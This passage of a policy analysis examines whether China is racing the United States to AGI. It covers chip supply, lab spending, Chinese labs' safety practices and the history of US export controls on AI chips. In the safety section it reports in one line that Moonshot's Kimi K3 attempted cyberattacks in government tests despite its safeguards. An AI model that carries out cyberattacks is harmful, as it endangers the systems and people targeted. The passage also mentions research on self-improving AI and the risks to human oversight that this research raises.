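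None of this measures how much computing power Chinese developers have, because Huawei is not China's only chipmaker, American chips go to customers around the world, and a year's production leaves out everything bought earlier. It also leaves out foreign chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad. Feith cites a central estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power. Renting could supply a quarter of the total by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Institute for Progress figures in Singh. Chinese companies rent this capacity from data centres abroad, mainly in Southeast Asia, and the BIS rule that took effect in November 2026 is meant to stop them.

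Feith cites complaints from Chinese executives who call the shortage of advanced chips their main constraint. They are fairly credible on this point because admitting a weakness is unlikely to help a company with customers or investors, though it may hope for more help from the state. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported in November that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips.

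Some companies may have better chips than they admit. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China. If he is right, a shortage of Huawei chips is weak evidence of what these four companies used.

Part of the reason the companies are only months behind despite having so few chips is that they have more than Huawei's output suggests. Bloomberg Intelligence adds that they take a leaner approach, which may sacrifice some performance. A follower also needs less computing power than a leader, since it can skip experiments that others have shown to be dead ends and can learn from published research or, in some cases, from the leader's outputs. And American companies use a good deal of their computing power to serve customers rather than to train new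 models.

China's other strengths are a poor substitute for chips. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, accepts that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but argues that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that electricity is no use for AI without chips. DeepSeek also had one-twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

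### The same remedy for a small gap and a large one

The House committee cited a three-month gap in a report that asked for wider export controls. Singh reports that policymakers in Washington discussed restricting Chinese models as well after Kimi K3 appeared to come close to the American leaders. Feith drew a similar conclusion from a large gap, telling the Senate that Huawei is "falling further behind" Nvidia and that this shows controls work and Congress should strengthen them.

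These positions can be consistent. The committee was describing models and Feith was describing chips, and China can be close behind in models but far behind in chips. It is also reasonable to tighten controls whether they are working or not working well enough. But an official who would recommend tighter controls whether the gap was three months or nine is not using its size as a reason. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian inferred from the policies they favoured that they thought "the larger, the better".

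The argument that chip controls must tighten because China is close behind would be much weaker if Chinese companies had caught up without restricted chips, since further restrictions would then do little to slow them. DePue's claim, if correct, supports the argument.

Feith's argument would be weaker if Chinese models were just as far behind before the first major chip controls in October 2022, but Epoch's comparison begins in 2023 and cannot show whether they were. The argument would also be weaker if the lag stayed at six or seven months for several years while the chip gap grew and BIS enforced the new rule, since Feith expects computing power to decide the contest. A longer lag would be harder to interpret, because American companies began to block distillation more effectively at about the same time as Washington restricted rented chips, and either change could have contributed to it.

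DeepSeek may provide a cleaner test in 2027, when it plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. If V5 is no further behind than Chinese models trained on Nvidia's chips, denying China those chips matters less than Feith thinks. If V5 is late or weak, his case is stronger, at least for DeepSeek.

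## What the companies and the Chinese government are trying to achieve

A company six months behind the leader may be trying to build AGI first, or it may be trying to sell cheap software to factories. American officials who speak of a race usually assume it is a race to AGI. This assumption is harder to check than the other claims because nobody can measure an aim. Speeches and plans provide some evidence, and spending often provides better evidence. The answer also depends on whose aims are meant, since Chinese officials and the founders of the leading laboratories describe different goals.

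### The government's plans

In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's "primary AI innovation centre" by 2030. Officials at the time were mostly interested in facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving vehicles and industrial automation, according to *An anon asks the question*, ChinaTalk's imagined debate from early 2025 between a believer and a sceptic about whether China is racing to AGI. A much-publicised "megaproject" spent about $300 million on dozens of small research projects. The 2017 plan is good evidence that the government wants to lead in AI, but not that it plans to build AGI.

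The term reached the top of the Party in spring 2023, when the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior leaders, stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence". The Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean AGI in the American sense, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that does many tasks instead of one. A few months later, an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily explained it in the general-purpose sense. The industry ministry then included the term in a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, for projects that planned data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025. Some American clusters had about 100,000. "AGI" is a defensible translation, but the size of the planned data centres suggests that the ministry meant general-purpose AI.

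The AI+ initiative is the government's most comprehensive AI strategy, and it does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Its main purpose is to spread AI through existing industries, partly to raise growth and partly to cope with an ageing population. The State Council's targets are for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

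In the five-year plan of March 2026, officials wrote that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", probably using the same ambiguous Chinese term. Transformer takes the cautious wording to mean that the government has not committed itself to any particular approach. That seems right, because the phrase gives no date or method. Still, the government has now included the term in its main economic plan, after leaving it out of AI+.

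China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country that adopts electricity a few years late loses some growth. An official who thinks of AI this way therefore has much less reason to gamble on being first than one who thinks of it as a decisive weapon, where coming second might mean losing everything.

The Chinese government is competing hard with the United States in AI, whether or not it is racing to AGI. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as the main battleground of the two countries' rivalry, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) notes that Chinese leaders want AI to strengthen the military as well as the economy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed in Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), calls AI "far and away the technology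 they care the most about".

State funding mostly follows the government's plans. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support over five years, to be shared among chips, data, robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and other fields. State-guided funds invested more than $184 billion in Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to a New York Times report summarised in enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*. Private investors in the United States put in $285 billion in 2025 alone. The same report says that Xi Jinping, visiting a technology park near Beijing in February 2026, praised the country's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. Someone who believes China is in an AI race could fairly cite that remark.

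### What the companies' leaders say

The founders are much less cautious than the officials. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said "Our destination is AGI", and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, who co-founded Z.ai, has spoken of research on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI his company's "ultimate goal" in early 2025, and that September described it as a step toward superintelligence. ByteDance's Seed team says it is looking for new approaches to general intelligence.

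The leaders do not all mean the same thing by AGI, however. Wu made a market forecast, saying that AGI would do more than 80 per cent of what humans can do and that, because wages make up half of global GDP, it would create the world's largest industry. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, their account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues write that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. The term is also fashionable, and Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that jokes about the hype. Baidu's Robin Li is more sceptical and has said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

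The most revealing statements come from leaked minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors. Bloomberg has not verified the minutes (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). But people familiar with the matter said Liang suspended a fundraising deal partly out of frustration over the leak, which suggests the minutes are genuine.

ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that AGI was the "main quest" and that most of the company's resources would go into it. He thinks the way to reach AGI is through models that keep learning after training, but he admitted that his team does not yet know how to build them. He also said DeepSeek had considered closing its consumer products. Investors usually prefer to hear about revenue, so these remarks are better evidence that he is sincere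 than a conference slogan would be.

The minutes are weaker evidence of a race. Liang expected the United States to keep its lead in capability for now, while China pushed down the price of AI as it has with manufactured goods. He said his researchers rarely work overtime and spend at least half their time on projects they choose themselves. Liang seems to want AGI very much, but he doesn't seem to be in a great hurry to reach it before OpenAI.

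### Money and business models

The table compares the five companies.

| Company | Main income | Money raised or committed | Weights and listing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Businesses that pay to use its hosted models | About $22 billion in two rounds | Open; plans to list in Shanghai in early 2027 |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud services | $52 billion over three years for cloud and AI hardware | Mostly open, with some models more closed; already listed |
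| Z.ai | Businesses and developers that use its models | $5 billion in its September round | Mostly open; listed in Hong Kong in January |
| Moonshot AI | Subscriptions and business customers | Listing may raise up to $5 billion | Mostly open; plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027 |
| ByteDance | Advertising | About $23 billion of investment planned for 2026 | Best models mostly closed; private |

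DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot must earn or raise the money for their research, while Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for it from their other businesses. The start-ups' revenue is growing fast. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, a projection from current subscriptions and contracts, rose from $300 million in June 2026 to $1 billion by October, according to The Straits Times. Liang told investors in September that DeepSeek's annualised revenue had reached $1 billion, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. In July, Z.ai was on track for $1 billion of sales.

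These sums are small by American standards. DeepSeek raised $15 billion in October, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Alibaba's $52 billion is about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon's capital spending in 2024 was $77.8 billion. Alibaba has since said it will spend more. The Financial Times reported ByteDance's $23 billion plan in December 2025.

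The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate used figures like these to argue that Chinese investors do not believe in AGI, and pointed out that no major Chinese AI start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, leaving aside DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. Valuations no longer support that argument. By October 2026 investors valued Moonshot at about $50 billion, and DeepSeek at about $74 billion before its latest round closed. Chinese companies still spend far less than American ones, but a company that cannot buy enough advanced chips will spend less on them even if it believes in AGI.

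The companies' plans to spend the money on AGI have also become more specific. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of all its departments, and that Z.ai plans to put the proceeds of a second listing, in mainland China, towards AGI. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* reports that Z.ai will spend $3 billion, about 60 per cent of its $5 billion, on its next models and a "fully self-training system".

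### Why they publish weights

DeepSeek's licence lets any company run its models without paying, so DeepSeek earns money from them only when customers prefer to have DeepSeek run them, and apparently enough do. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that Liang argued a company can be open source and still make money, and that he expects to keep DeepSeek's most advanced models open.

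Graylin and colleagues think the companies release open models more for commercial reasons than political ones. Chatbots and other text services earn little in China, so the laboratories increasingly depend on foreign customers, who can try an open model before paying for a hosted one. Laboratory leaders said the government had not pressed them to close their weights, and they described Alibaba's more closed approach to certain models as a business decision.

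The Chinese government has its own reasons to favour open models. Xi put openness at the centre of his speech to the Shanghai conference in July 2026, where China also presented a new AI cooperation organisation with 29 founding countries, many of them developing economies. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance and analysed the speech for Graylin and colleagues' collection, infers that Beijing rejects the idea that a lead of a few months at the frontier could be decisive. The inference is reasonable, because a government that expected the best model to confer lasting dominance would be foolish to let Moonshot publish Kimi K3 for Americans to download. However, a company that is behind gives away less by publishing than a leader would, so China's openness might end if its companies took the lead. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering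 limits on overseas access to the country's most capable models.

### What the companies do about safety

According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, and largely do not prioritize the risk of losing control over advanced AI. The rules mainly concern content. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and regulators have usually used it to mean public order and control of information. An American who reads that a Chinese company has passed a "safety assessment" may therefore misunderstand what was tested.

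Several companies have made broader voluntary promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish plans for managing severe risks. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed a domestic set of commitments on testing, safety teams and transparency.

An outside rating suggests that practice lags behind the promises. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all got grades in the D range, and none had published a framework for severe risks of the kind the leading American companies have. But xAI and Meta got grades in the D range too, and the best grade, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI, was only a C+. The institute did not grade Moonshot or ByteDance.

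The five companies differ in what they have done since 2025:

- DeepSeek added safety tests to the version of its R1 paper that appeared in the journal Nature in September 2025. In the leaked minutes, the dangers of AGI never come up.
- Alibaba's Qwen team publishes a filter model, Qwen3Guard, that other developers can use to catch harmful requests.
- Z.ai's Tang has warned that self-improving AI would create new risks for human oversight, according to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*. His company is also paying to build such a system.
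- Moonshot released Kimi K3 with safeguards that did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in government tests.
- ByteDance researchers helped write a September 2026 paper on self-improving AI that calls for verified tests before a system deploys any update to itself.

Some Chinese developers told Graylin that US chip controls make the problem worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will test less thoroughly. They have an obvious interest in saying so. The controls probably do have a small effect, but xAI and Meta have plenty of chips and scored about as badly.

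Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute gave Thompson a different explanation. He said Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to build on American companies' work on alignment and security. If so, their neglect of severe risks depends partly on staying behind, because a company that overtook Anthropic would have no one else's safety research to build on.

China also has no single body that can insist on testing a company's model for such risks. Paul Triolo, who attended the Shanghai conference, regards the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory as perhaps the country's most capable evaluator. The lab published a framework for frontier risks in July 2025. But it also develops models itself, and Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to a rival's model before release.

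### The argument that China is not racing to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, is the best-known critic of the race claim. He and Loke argued in a 2025 essay for The Wire China that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They gave four main pieces of evidence:

1. Most influential policy advisers in China doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods probably inadequate to reach it.
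2. The top leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target.
3. The government's response to strong models from Zhipu and DeepSeek was to promote adoption through AI+.
4. There was no sign of a major state investment in a single AGI project, comparable to the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also pointed to China's work on AI governance, including a new network of safety institutions and a proposal for global technical standards. This is less persuasive, because a government can regulate an industry and race at the same time. The lack of a central project is much stronger evidence. Building AGI by the methods American companies use would require an enormous concentration of chips. In 2026, Transformer reported that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralise computing power, in an article based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh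 co-wrote.

All four points concern the government and its advisers, so Liang could still mean everything he says about AGI. The claim about "China" in the essay's title is therefore too broad, in the same way as the claim the essay criticises. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more careful to limit their claim to the present. They write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and argue that the United States should avoid provoking it.

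### The case on the other side

Thompson interviewed a dozen experts in September 2026 and found that certainty was weakening that China had no interest in AGI. Chorzempa, who called himself an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe. He cited the founders' statements and several laboratories' talk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research needed to build better AI systems.

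The paper by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions describes five stages of AI self-improvement but gives no timetable. At first, an AI system only makes improvements that engineers have designed. It then starts choosing its own improvements, and later decides what new information it needs. In the final stage, it keeps refining the methods by which it improves. The paper shows that serious people in China are working on the idea, but Qian warns that American readers often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

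The paper weakens the common generalisation that Chinese scientists expect AGI to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans expect it to come suddenly, through software. Several prominent Chinese scientists do expect the slower route, but Liang told investors that research on models of the physical world was "irrelevant" to reaching higher intelligence and that self-improving AI would solve robotics later.

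The official language has changed as well. In its 2025 safety framework, China's internet regulator warned that AI might make "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" and compete with humanity for control. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival in a *zhineng baofa*. This is usually translated as "intelligence explosion", though some Chinese readers take it as the looser "intelligence burst", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. Both institutions evidently take very powerful AI seriously, but their warnings are weak evidence that China is racing to build it, and the *Qiushi* article did not call for either speeding up or slowing down. jacquesthibs suggests that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

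ChinaTalk judged that its sceptic made the stronger case, especially on government policy, and added that the question "assumes a monolith where none exists". It also warned that its arguments were a snapshot, and one is already out of date. The sceptic said that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips, and that a real believer in AGI would be pulling scattered chips together. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at one data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. If Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, as Feith told the Senate, 160,000 Huawei chips are equivalent to about 20,000 to 32,000 of Nvidia's. The cluster would be modest by American standards, but it is the kind of commitment the sceptic said was missing.

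The government could change course just as quickly. It already has investment funds, state-owned telecom companies that run data centres, and a political system built for mobilisation campaigns. Its present priorities therefore offer only limited reassurance about what it will do in 2028, particularly if an American company seems close to AGI.

Officials might also be hiding their aims. ChinaTalk's believer dismisses their cautious statements as diplomacy meant to avoid alarming Washington. This possibility is a good reason to give spending more weight than speeches. A large project would be difficult to hide, though, because chips are scarce. If the state took 100,000 of the best ones, companies such as Alibaba and Z.ai would have to do without them, and their releases would probably be delayed. A small research programme would be much easier to conceal.

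### Signs that would separate the two readings

Many events, such as a speech about AGI, a new state fund or a record fundraising round, would be unsurprising whether the government was racing or merely promoting an important industry. The signs in the table better distinguish between the two.

| What to watch | If the state were racing to AGI | If it mainly wanted wide adoption | Position in late 2026 |
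|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Most go to one project | Many companies share them | Spread among several companies |
| Official targets | A date and budget for AGI | Targets for use in industry | Adoption targets; "explore" paths to general AI |
| Leading laboratories | The state merges them or assigns them tasks | They compete for customers | Competing and preparing to list |
| Best models | The state keeps them secret | Companies publish when it pays | Mostly published; officials have considered limits |
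| Regulation | Leading laboratories get exemptions | Rules slow some releases | Rules remain; DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly under investigation |

Chips are the most useful sign because they are hard to fake, but pooling them could serve either adoption or a race. According to RAND, China is building a National Integrated Computing Network to pool capacity across public and private data centres. The network supports adoption if many companies and universities can use it, and would support a race only if officials reserved a large part of its capacity for one model. Likewise, DeepSeek's data centre is evidence about DeepSeek, not the government, unless the state pays for it or diverts other companies' chips to fill it.

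Secrecy is harder to interpret. If Beijing stopped Moonshot from publishing its next model, the reason could be a race, but it could also be fear of misuse, a wish to protect a valuable export or retaliation for American controls. The last three reasons would not easily explain the secrecy if chips and staff were also moved to the same project.

The distribution of Huawei's chips may be the next indication of whether the government is determined to reach AGI first. Triolo expects the government to help decide who gets them as SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, expands its most advanced production lines. In the leaked minutes, Liang said that Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its new Ascend 950 chips, fewer than the larger internet companies received. A government set on reaching AGI first would be unlikely to divide its scarcest resource that way.

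## How controls moved from named companies to the whole country

US officials cannot rule out that the Chinese government will take over DeepSeek's chips for its own projects, and they increasingly write export rules on the assumption that it might. In 1996 American firms could sell computers to China without a licence up to a limit on computing power, which was three and a half times as high for a university as for an army unit. Thirty years later, a data centre in Japan may need a licence for its Nvidia chips because of where one customer's parent company is headquartered.

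Kot gives the fullest explanation of this change. American officials restricted military buyers in China, then extended the controls to the whole country when they stopped believing they could tell military buyers from civilian ones.

### Why officials stop sorting companies

Kot starts from the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm too. Technology with both civilian and military uses makes this worse, because outsiders may not know whether a purchase is for military use. Distinguishability, or how easily they can tell, depends partly on the technology. But the technology alone doesn't explain why Washington worries less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress, so Kot adds two variables that describe the country.

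Kot examines how far private firms are subordinate to the state and how closely the civilian and military industries are integrated. Signs of subordination include state shareholders, Party influence on company boards, laws that oblige firms to support state goals, and officials' power to interfere in deals. For integration, Kot looks for a national strategy to combine the two industries, military purchases of commercial products, and defence firms that have moved into civilian markets.

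Governments move from restricting named companies to restricting whole countries in steps. Officials begin by screening buyers. They discover that some apparently civilian buyers pass goods to the military, or that a restricted buyer has set up a new firm to keep buying. Once officials conclude that such cases are normal, a rule for the whole country seems like the only one that will work, because checking every buyer is slow and expensive.

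US controls on China have roughly followed the Chinese state's control over the economy. The United States kept a near-total embargo on Mao's China, where the state ran the economy. It relaxed its controls as private business grew under Deng Xiaoping and his successors, then tightened them as Xi Jinping promoted military-civil fusion and strengthened the Party's hold on companies.

The 1980s fit less well than this outline suggests. The United States wanted a stronger Chinese army as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and sold China torpedoes, artillery-locating radar and equipment for making shells. Kot accepts that distinguishability did not matter then. It began to matter after the United States banned arms sales to China in 1989 over the Tiananmen killings but kept selling it civilian technology. That leaves only two periods to compare, from 1989 until Xi took power and since then,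 and relations between the two countries were worse in the second.

Kot acknowledges that hostility may be the real cause, because officials who fear China may both tighten controls and suspect every company of military ties. Ruling this out would require two periods with equal hostility but different distinguishability, which Kot warns may not exist. Kot also treats distinguishability as an interpretation, and cites scholars who find the American civilian and defence sectors more deeply intertwined than China's. The theory is therefore more useful for understanding how American officials reasoned than for judging whether they were right.

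### Sorting buyers by use

In the 1990s the United States could no longer control the supply of most dual-use technology. COCOM, which had coordinated Western export controls, dissolved in 1994, and European firms were keen to sell to China. The "Run Faster" coalition of American officials argued that refusing sales would mainly hurt American technology companies, on which the US military increasingly relied. They could defend this position only if the goods did not strengthen the Chinese army, so they needed a way to tell which buyers posed that risk.

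The 1996 rules on high-performance computers set separate speed limits for civilian and military buyers in China, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Without a licence, a civilian buyer could import a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS and a military buyer one of up to 2,000. A university could therefore import a 5,000-MTOPS computer without a licence, but an army research institute needed one. The system depended on the seller knowing who the buyer was and on the university keeping the computer.

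Under the "China rule" of 2007, BIS would generally approve exports for civilian use and refuse those that would make a direct and significant contribution to China's military capabilities. For 20 sensitive product categories, exporters needed a licence if they knew or had reason to suspect that the goods were for military use. The rule also allowed civilian buyers in China to qualify, based on their own record, as "validated end-users", which could receive eligible goods without a separate licence for each shipment.

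Controls of this kind did not restrict most trade. In 2020 the United States exported $22.6 billion of controlled dual-use technology to China, and 97.9 per cent of it went without a licence, according to figures Kot cites.

### The Entity List after Huawei

The Entity List began in 1997 as a warning about buyers that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The government later widened the grounds for listing to cover other threats to national security and foreign policy. BIS added Huawei in May 2019, mainly because it said the company had violated sanctions on Iran. The number of Chinese entries grew almost sixfold over the next six years.

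| Reason for listing Chinese entities | May 2019 | March 2025 | Increase | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military end use in China | 132 | 712 | 580 | 66% |
| Diversion to Russia | 2 | 132 | 130 | 15% |
| Other diversion | 48 | 139 | 91 | 10% |
| Human rights | 0 | 76 | 76 | 9% |

Kot used a program to collect the entries and a language model to sort them by the reasons officials gave. The military category is probably broad, since a word search found "military modernization" in the stated reasons for only 471 Chinese entities. "Military-civil fusion", the policy American officials most often cite for distrusting Chinese companies in general, appeared for 175, about one in six of the Chinese entities.

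Kot uses these counts to show that officials increasingly thought Chinese firms were helping the army. Officials may also have been looking harder, so the counts are not proof that more firms were doing so.

A listing also did not end all trade with a company, because suppliers could still get licences to sell to it. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved 301 licences worth almost $103 billion for suppliers to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, both on the list, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. BIS cautioned that approvals do not show what the companies received.

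### From October 2022 to the diffusion rule

On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment sent to China. Earlier rules had covered chips made or modified for weapons. The new rules covered ordinary commercial chips, so the same licence requirement applied to a Chinese hospital and a missile designer. BIS justified the rules on military grounds, including nuclear weapons and faster battlefield decisions, and on human rights grounds. But the export-control specialists Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, whom Kot quotes, concluded that officials now saw advanced chipmaking and supercomputing in China as a danger "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use".

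The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2022 rule had depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia had responded by making versions with slower connections. BIS replaced that test with one based on computing power relative to the chip's size and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

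In October 2023, BIS also introduced a headquarters test for AI chips. It required a licence for advanced chips sent to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Alibaba, for example, could no longer avoid the controls by having its chips delivered to Singapore.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls with the AI diffusion rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners got easy access. China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained almost completely excluded. Most countries fell in between, with limits on how many chips each could import and conditions meant to prevent resale to China.

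Exporters never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Allies and American technology companies objected to it, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025), and in May 2025, days before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration kept the older controls on companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

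BIS also issued guidance that applied the same test to Chinese-made technology. It warned that any advanced AI chip designed by a company headquartered in China had probably involved a breach of US export rules, and that anyone using one, anywhere in the world, risked a violation. BIS inferred a company's likely conduct from the location of its headquarters. That inference was reasonable for Huawei, whose suppliers faced specific restrictions, but it is weaker for a new designer that BIS has never investigated.

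### The H20 and H200, and one description with two remedies

Two decisions about Nvidia chips interrupted the move towards country-wide restriction. In July 2025 the Trump administration lifted its three-month-old ban on the H20. In December it agreed to sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's computing power by the measure BIS uses.

The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that such licences would be refused with case-by-case review. The conditions published in the Federal Register capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and required buyers to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. Sellers also had to have the chips tested in the United States, where a new 25 per cent tariff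 applied to them, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). BIS was again judging buyers individually, although military-civil fusion had not changed.

Supporters and opponents of chip sales to China described the country in much the same way, as a single rival that was behind in chips and determined to catch up. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a July 2025 television interview that the United States should sell enough to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. On this view, Huawei loses a customer whenever a Chinese company buys Nvidia chips instead.

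John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, argued that the H20 was much better than anything Huawei could produce in quantity, so selling it would give China capabilities it lacked. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, he proposed a limit that would stay just ahead of China's mass-produced chips. That limit would still permit some sales, so he and Lutnick partly disagreed about how good the chips should be.

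President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, reportedly in part because Huawei was improving. Moolenaar disputed that reasoning in a letter, which The Straits Times summarises in *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. He wrote that Huawei's gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next chip would be worse because Chinese factories would have to make it. The argument over sales depends on whether Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips delay switching to Huawei's, and on how much they achieve with the extra computing power in the meantime, so calling China a rival cannot settle it.

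By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but none had received any. Lutnick said Beijing was blocking the purchases to protect its own chip industry and avoid dependence on the United States, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. Beijing's response helped Lutnick's case because Chinese officials evidently took the danger of dependence seriously, but it also hurt his case because a government that sees the danger can refuse the chips.

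In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that BIS had approved, in 21 licences, 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips Nvidia and AMD had asked to ship. The former White House official Chris McGuire called it "astonishing" that more than 30 per cent were for firms the Pentagon had designated Chinese military companies, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

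That percentage is based on the list after the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June 2026. BIS approved the chips between December 2025 and May 2026, when only Tencent was formally on the list. Tencent's 150,000 chips were 17 per cent of the total. BIS did have some warning about Alibaba and BYD, because the Pentagon posted a list that included them in February and withdrew it within minutes. A Commerce official testified in July that very few chips had been shipped, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

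### The rule of 16 November 2026

After 2023, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, largely because data centres there rented out computing power to Chinese companies. The rule BIS released on 16 November 2026 targets this business.

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to or for companies that fall under the headquarters test. The test covers any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. It therefore applies to a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore but not to a Microsoft laboratory in Beijing, although chips sent to Beijing need a licence for another reason.

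TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An Nvidia H100 or H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At that rate, 12 million TPP equals about 758 chips, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) rounds to 750. The number is smaller for newer chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330, which matches Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of 36,000.

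The threshold limits how fast a company can compute, but not the total amount. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. With 757 H800s, which is just under the threshold, the same work would take about five months instead of two. A company could still train a model like V3 on rented chips, but it would fall behind rivals with larger clusters, and today's leading models need far more computing power.

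BIS tried to stop customers from splitting their orders to stay under the threshold. It counts data centres together if they are linked and share work. Even a small data centre needs a licence for its chips if a Chinese company is its only remote user or uses more than half of its capacity. The rule also covers indirect customers, such as a French company that rents chips to train a model for Alibaba. If a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use.

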